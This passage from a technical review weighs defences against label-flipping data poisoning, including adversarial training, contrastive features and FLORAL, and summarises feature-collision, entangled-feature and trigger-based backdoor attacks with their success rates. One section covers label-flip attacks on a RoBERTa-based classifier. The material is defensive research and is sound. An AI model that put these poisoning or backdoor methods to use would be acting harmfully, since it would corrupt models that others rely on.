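In the memorisation-dilation experiments, the features spread out after the labels were flipped, so the spread was an effect of the flips. A correlation between spread features and memorised labels in a finished network therefore doesn't show that spread made the network vulnerable. *Towards Harnessing Feature Embedding for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) reports results consistent with this order. Early in training on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, the features still grouped pictures by true class, and the wrong labels affected the features less than they affected the network's predictions. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from two-dimensional plots, which distort distances.

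To test whether spread is also a cause, researchers have to fix the features before the flipped labels can affect them. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this on CIFAR-10 in *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels*. Using correct labels, they trained one network with cross-entropy and another with a contrastive loss, which pulls pictures of the same class into a tight cluster. They then froze the features and trained only a final linear layer on labels with either 80% random noise or 40% noise between similar classes. The layer trained on the contrastive features memorised fewer wrong labels and was more accurate on test pictures.

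The flips couldn't have changed the frozen features, so the features must have caused the difference. But the contrastive loss may also have pushed the clusters further apart, so tightness isn't the only possible explanation. The final layer had only about one parameter for every ten training pictures, which limits how much it could memorise in any case. A victim of label flipping also wouldn't have a correctly labelled dataset to learn the features from.

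Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, avoid needing correct labels by learning the features without any labels. The network learns to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture, such as crops and recoloured copies. They prove that a penalised linear layer trained on such features recovers the true label of every training picture if the share of random flips is below

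(K − 1)/(K + r − 1) − (a correction for spread),

where K is the number of classes and r is the size of the largest sub-class divided by that of the smallest. Sub-classes are distinct groups within a class, such as apples and oranges within "fruit". With ten classes and equal sub-classes, the limit is 90% minus the correction, and with r = 2 it is 82% minus the correction. The correction shrinks as the sub-classes become more compact. In their more general theorem, it also grows as the penalty gets weaker, much as the kernel example needs close points and a large enough λ.

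The advantage is smaller when the whole network can change. A network that started from these features and trained on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise still memorised the flipped labels, but later. With MixUp, learning the features first raised accuracy from 40.7% to 74.8% at 80% noise, but only from 89.7% to 90.8% at 20%. Compact features probably make even less difference at a flip rate of 1% or 2%, where there is little accuracy to recover.

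### Three distances that "separation" can mean

The arguments that distance protects a model and that it exposes one mostly concern different quantities. The argument for protection requires classes to be far apart relative to the spread within each class, which keeps points away from the boundary. Exposure is instead argued from the distance between a flipped point and its nearest correctly labelled neighbours, measured in length-scales.

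In the kernel model, we can change these distances one at a time. The example has two classes of ten points each, with one flipped label in class +1 and λ = 0.1. Each new point in the table belongs to class +1 and is as far from the training points as they are from one another.

| Distance within each class | Distance to the other class | Prediction at the flipped point | Prediction at a new point |
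|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32ℓ | 1.18ℓ | +0.18 | +0.77 |
| 0.32ℓ | many ℓ | +0.19 | +0.79 |
| 1.18ℓ | many ℓ | −0.71 | +0.71 |

Spreading out the points within each class makes the model fit the wrong label at a flipped point, whereas moving the classes further apart barely changes its prediction there. Suya and colleagues found that greater separation between classes relative to the spread within them usually helps against inserted points. Their finding is therefore compatible with the claim that isolated flips are easy to memorise.

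Within-class spread and nearest-neighbour distance can also differ. If "fruit" consists of a tight cluster of apples and a distant cluster of oranges, the class has a large spread, but every apple with a flipped label still has close neighbours with correct labels. More data also reduces the nearest-neighbour distance without changing the spread, though slowly when the features vary in many directions. If the points fill a ten-dimensional region, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as much data.

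A flipped label should do the least harm when the classes are far apart and each class consists of dense clusters. A network that pushes all its points away from one another, including those of the same class, might separate the classes widely but leave a mislabelled point without the close, correctly labelled neighbours that would counteract the flip.

### Rescaling changes every distance and no prediction

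Raw distances in feature space have no fixed meaning. A network's last layer computes a score w · z + b for each class, where z is the feature vector. Multiply every feature by 10 and divide the weights w by 10, and the score becomes

(w/10) · (10z) + b = w · z + b.

The between-class distance, the within-class spread and the distance to every neighbour are all ten times as large, but every prediction on clean and attacked images is the same as before. So a larger raw distance can't by itself make a trained network more or less sensitive to label flips.

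Rescaling the features doesn't change NC₁ or the ratio of between-class distance to within-class spread. It does change the memorisation measure of Nguyen and colleagues, which adds up raw distances. Their theory predicts larger features under cross-entropy than under label smoothing, so scale alone could explain some of the difference in memorisation, but none of the difference in dilation.

Rescaling does matter if someone trains a new model on the features and keeps its settings the same. In the second row of the table, multiplying the features by 10 without changing ℓ lowers the similarity within a class from 0.95 to 0.006. The prediction at the flipped point then goes from +0.19 to −0.90, although the points are arranged identically. Multiplying ℓ by 10 as well restores the original result. Scale also affects a linear layer with a penalty on its squared weights, because features ten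 times as large need weights only a tenth as large, which reduces the penalty by a factor of 100.

The relevant length-scale for a neural network has to be estimated, because it isn't an explicit setting. One way would be to flip a single label, retrain the network several times with and without the flip, and measure how far from that example the predictions change. Dividing an example's distance to its nearest correctly labelled neighbour by this length-scale would give a measure of isolation that doesn't depend on the units of the features.

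## How adversarial training changes feature distances and resistance to other poisons

Adversarial training could change two separate distances in feature space. Let z(x) be the feature vector that a network computes for picture x. The first distance, ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖, is how far a small change δ to a picture can move its features. The second, ‖z(xᵢ) − z(xⱼ)‖, is the distance between the features of two different training pictures. Adversarial training tends to limit the first distance, but its objective does not refer to the second.

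Suppose two classes lie 10 apart in a standard network's feature space and 6 apart in an adversarially trained network's. If an adversary can move a picture's features by 9 in the standard network but by only 1 in the adversarially trained one, the second network is far more robust even though its classes are closer together. Many poisoning attacks depend on how far an adversary can move a point in feature space, while the arguments about flipped labels depend on the distances between training points.

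### Do robust networks separate classes more or less?

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of image network for 400 epochs, long enough to fit every training image, and looked for neural collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) introduced the term and found that the class centres end up equally far from their common mean and at equal angles to one another. With ten classes, that angle is about 96°, the widest possible if every pair of centres has the same angle.

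On CIFAR-10, the standard networks formed this arrangement but were still not robust. Attacks with a radius of 8 moved the features of training images from their own class to almost exactly the direction of another class's centre. Random noise of a similar size had little effect.

PGD-trained networks formed the same arrangement, even when Su and colleagues perturbed the training pictures, but the points of each class were more spread out than in a standard network. TRADES networks didn't collapse. Their within-class spread, relative to the distance between classes, was roughly ten times that of PGD-trained networks, although they fitted the training data just as well. Standard networks do not collapse on test pictures, and both kinds of adversarially trained network were further from collapse than standard ones.

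Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability*, also concluded that adversarial training leaves classes looser and less separated. Their evidence is weaker because they judged this from two-dimensional plots of CIFAR-10 test features. When they added a loss term that pulls each class together and pushes different classes apart, robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 1.7 points higher than with PGD training. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise starts from the observation that ordinary adversarial training doesn't explicitly address overlap between classes.

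*RDI* (2025) reports the opposite. It defines an index of separation,

(D_between − D_within) / max(D_between, D_within),

where D_between is the average distance from the class centres to their common mean, and D_within is the average distance from points to their own class's centre. Nearly all the adversarially trained networks scored higher than their standard counterparts, over five image datasets.

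How the distances are measured could explain much of the disagreement. The vectors in *RDI* have one entry per class, so they seem to be the network's output scores rather than the features before its final layer. The index also groups pictures by the class the network predicts, not by their true class, which hides overlap between the classes. For example, if two classes lie on a line with centres at −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that splits them at 0 is right 84% of the time. Grouping the points by true class gives an index of 0.20, but grouping them by prediction gives 0.44, because every misclassified point then counts as a member of the class it was mistaken for.

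On balance, adversarially trained networks probably have less separation between classes relative to the spread within them, especially on test pictures and with TRADES. By itself, that should make them more sensitive to flipped labels, since more points lie near a boundary and a mislabelled picture has fewer close neighbours. But memorising a flip depends on the distance from a training picture to its nearest correctly labelled neighbour, measured in units of the network's length-scale, and none of these studies measured that. Adversarial training also makes a network's predictions change more gradually, so its length-scale may grow by more than the distances do.

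### Feature collision needs a large move in feature space

In a feature-collision attack, the attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular test picture, say an airplane t. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) starts from a training picture b of a frog and looks for a poison p that minimises

‖z(p) − z(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖².

The left-hand term brings the poison's features close to the airplane's, and the right-hand term keeps the image looking like the frog, so anyone checking its label, "frog", would see it as correct. If the victim keeps the features fixed and retrains only the last layer, fitting the poison is likely to make the network classify the airplane as a frog too.

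The attack is harder if the victim retrains the whole network. A single poison failed in that case because training moved its features back among those of the other frogs. The attackers needed 50 poisons to succeed, each with the airplane overlaid at 30% opacity.

Adversarial training removes the sensitivity that this attack exploits. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, tested a later version that surrounds the target's features with poisons. They changed pixel values in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale and retrained only the last layer. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials against an undefended network but in only one of 20 against a network adversarially trained with a radius of 8. The defence also lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 77.8%.

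None of this directly helps against a flipped label. The attacker does not change the image, so δ is zero and the image's features do not move in either network. A successful collision produces a poison with the features of an airplane and the label "frog". Adversarial training can keep the poison from acquiring those features, but an airplane with a flipped label already has them.

The outcome then depends on whether the network fits the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues also developed a defence that creates poisons during training and teaches the network to classify other pictures correctly despite them. When poisons did come close to the target, the defended network gave them the target's class instead of the class on their labels. A network that resisted flips would behave the same way, but this one learned to do so from training against poisons, not from ordinary adversarial training.

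### Poisons that perturb the whole training set

An attacker can also perturb training pictures slightly to lower overall accuracy, keeping every label correct. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that adversarial training is a principled defence. Let D be the clean data and D̂ a version in which the attacker has moved each picture by at most ε. For any classifier f,

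(expected loss of f on D) ≤ (expected worst-case loss of f on D̂ within radius ε).

Each original picture lies within ε of its perturbed version, so the search for the worst picture around the perturbed one includes the original. A network with a low adversarial loss on the poisoned data must therefore have a low ordinary loss on the clean data.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, adding a faint random pattern to every image, the same within each class but different between classes, cut a standard ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.6% to 10.1%. The network apparently learned the patterns instead of the objects. A PGD-trained network's accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 84.6%. Across six such attacks, the standard network scored between 9.4% and 61.4%, and the PGD-trained one between 82.8% and 86.7%.

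The theorem doesn't apply to flipped labels, and Tao and colleagues explicitly exclude label changes. If a picture of a cat is labeled "truck", the worst-case loss around the picture limits the loss for "truck", whereas clean accuracy depends on the conflicting loss for "cat".

Counting errors instead of losses repairs the inequality. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the clean error is at most η above the adversarial error on the poisoned data. But when the attacker only flips labels, the clean error is also at most η above the ordinary error on that data, so this argument is no reason to prefer adversarial training.

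For a standard network, perturbing training pictures can have nearly the same effect as flipping their labels. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) perturbed training pictures until a network misclassified them, then trained new networks on the results. With the original, correct labels, the new networks could do worse than guessing. Replacing those labels with the first network's wrong predictions returned accuracy almost to normal. A cat picture with enough hidden dog features works much like a dog picture, so labelling it "cat" has much the same effect as flipping a dog picture's label. Adversarial training stops the network from relying on the hidden features, so it counters this kind of poisoning but not poisoning that changes the labels themselves.

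Adversarial training can fail even against poisons that perturb the pictures. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points, using a perturbation radius of 8 for both the poison and the training. They compare this drop to the effect of discarding 83% of the training data, leaving 8,500 pictures.

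Their attack makes different classes share "entangled" features, so the classes become harder to tell apart. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. One pushes each picture's features away from the centre of its own class, and the other pulls them towards the centre of the nearest other class.

This supports the view that an adversarially trained network needs well-separated classes, but it is weak evidence of how many flipped labels such a network can tolerate. The attack makes pictures less informative, whereas a flip gives an informative picture a misleading label. Chen and colleagues' results for PGD training at flip rates of 20% and 40% are much better evidence of that tolerance.

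### Robust networks and backdoors

Weng, Lee and Wu's *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) provides the best-known evidence that robustness can make poisoning more effective. They placed a small sticker in the corner of some training pictures from one class, without changing any labels. The attack succeeds when the trained network assigns that class to other pictures with the sticker. Switching from standard training to PGD training raised the success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet.

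Weng and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that survive small perturbations. A sticker survives these perturbations because it changes a few pixels by a lot, and it reliably indicates the attacker's class. This argument doesn't fully explain why a trigger that only removed the blue from a small region also worked better against the robust network than against the standard one on CIFAR-10 (72.4% against 33.5%), since the researchers regard that trigger as a non-robust feature.

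Later work shows that the trade-off depends on the kind of change a network trains against. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The backdoor's success rate was 69.9% with a noisy checkerboard and 79.7% with a logo. When they pasted random patches from other images into the training images, both rates fell to about 26%, while clean accuracy stayed above 91%. This is consistent with the original finding, since the defence trains on patches rather than on small changes to every pixel.

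The trade-off also helps defenders, because one existing defence worked better on adversarially trained networks. This defence reconstructs the trigger from the finished network and then retrains the network to ignore it. It cut the sticker's success on ImageNet from 65.4% to 1.1%.

The backdoor results don't carry over to random label flips, because random flips add no sticker to the images for the network to learn. Even FLIP, the backdoor attack that changes only labels, leaves its trigger out of the training images. An adversarially trained network might well resist FLIP's faint wave trigger, if the wave is within the attack radius, and still be vulnerable to its corner patch trigger, but the sticker experiments don't test either.

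### Does a longer length-scale protect?

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies backdoors that combine a trigger with a wrong label, which brings them closer to label flipping. The theory uses kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel. Suppose m poisoned points with label y lie together at a distance r from a test point, and no other training points matter there. The poison then changes the prediction by

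y · exp(−r² / 2ℓ²) · m/(c + m),

where c is the strength of the penalty. The effect grows with the number of poisons but levels off.

The proposed defence penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is closely related to adversarial training because, for small input changes of Euclidean size ε, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the size of that gradient. Granziol proves that the penalty reduces a kernel model's capacity to fit its training data, and argues that the penalty acts like a longer kernel length-scale.

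A longer length-scale seems to make the network more vulnerable to poisons, although Granziol argues that it makes the network safer because it makes it harder for a poison to count as close to the test point. A poison counts as close when r is much smaller than ℓ, which is easier to satisfy when ℓ is longer. In the formula, with r = 1 and m = c, doubling ℓ from 1 to 2 raises the poison's effect from 0.30y to 0.44y.

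A longer length-scale can still protect against flips because it also lets more correctly labelled neighbours influence the prediction, an effect the formula leaves out. Suppose ten points with the correct label +1 lie together, and one point with the flipped label −1 lies a distance of 1 away. With λ = 0.1, kernel ridge regression predicts −0.78 at the flipped point when ℓ = 1, −0.43 when ℓ = 2 and +0.15 when ℓ = 4. At ℓ = 4, the model no longer fits the flip, but it would also fail to fit a correctly labelled but unusual example in the same position, so the protection reduces accuracy.

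The experiments vary the gradient penalty, not the length-scale itself. They used a 110-layer image network, and the following results are for 2% poisoned training data with random cropping and mirroring:

| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
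| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty had almost eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. With five times as much training, the attack succeeded 70.7% of the time even under the strongest penalty. Much of the protection evidently came from delaying the backdoor, just as adversarial training delays the memorising of flipped labels. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have produced networks that are "immune to data poisoning".

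This is better evidence about label flips than the sticker experiments, because the labels are wrong and the penalty resembles adversarial training. But the poisoned pictures all share a trigger, so they reinforce one another, whereas the network usually has to memorise each randomly flipped label separately. A penalty strong enough to stop a backdoor might therefore be stronger than necessary for isolated flips.

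### FLORAL trains against label flips themselves

A more direct defence is to let the adversary change labels during training. FLORAL, the method in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, does this for a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. The classifier predicts the sign of

Σ λᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b,

where each training point has a weight λᵢ between 0 and a limit C. Points with large weights have the most influence on the boundary. Each round of training has three steps:

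1. Rank the training points by weight and select the top B.
2. Flip the labels of k of these points at random. In the experiments, B was 2k.
3. Update the weights by one gradient step on the altered labels, then project them back to values that satisfy the classifier's constraints.

Repeating this should keep the boundary from depending heavily on a few labels. *NoiLIn*, by contrast, flips labels at random and still perturbs the images.

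One experiment used 2,000 artificial points in two dimensions, forming two classes. The attacker flipped labels far from the boundary of a linear classifier. The comparison included a standard network and a PGD-trained one, which makes it a rare paired test at low flip rates, though with chosen flips. The final accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

| Flip rate | Standard network | PGD-trained network | Ordinary SVM | FLORAL |
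|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 92.6% | 93.7% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 85.3% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 82.6% | 87.1% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 64.7% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 76.8% |

FLORAL lost no accuracy at a 5% flip rate and was the most accurate method at every rate above zero. The paper concludes that ordinary adversarial training isn't an adequate defence against label poisoning, but the PGD-trained network was more accurate than the standard one at every flip rate except 10%, where the two were almost equal. At their best epochs, the PGD-trained network led by 6.8 points at that rate.

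This fits the argument that adversarial training helps where correct neighbours are close, since 2,000 points in two dimensions lie close together. CIFAR-10 images are much further apart relative to the usual attack radius, so the result may not carry over to them. The PGD-trained network also did better at 15% than at 10%, so differences of a point or two between the networks mean little.

On 50,000 film reviews, FLORAL replaced the final layer of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, with an SVM trained against label flips. The attacker flipped the labels of influential reviews. With 10% of the labels flipped, the accuracies of FLORAL and RoBERTa were within 0.1 points of each other. With 40% flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4% and RoBERTa 77.2%. An ordinary SVM on the same kind of features reached 85.8%, so nearly all of FLORAL's gain came from replacing the final layer with an SVM, and only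 about 0.6 points came from training against flips.
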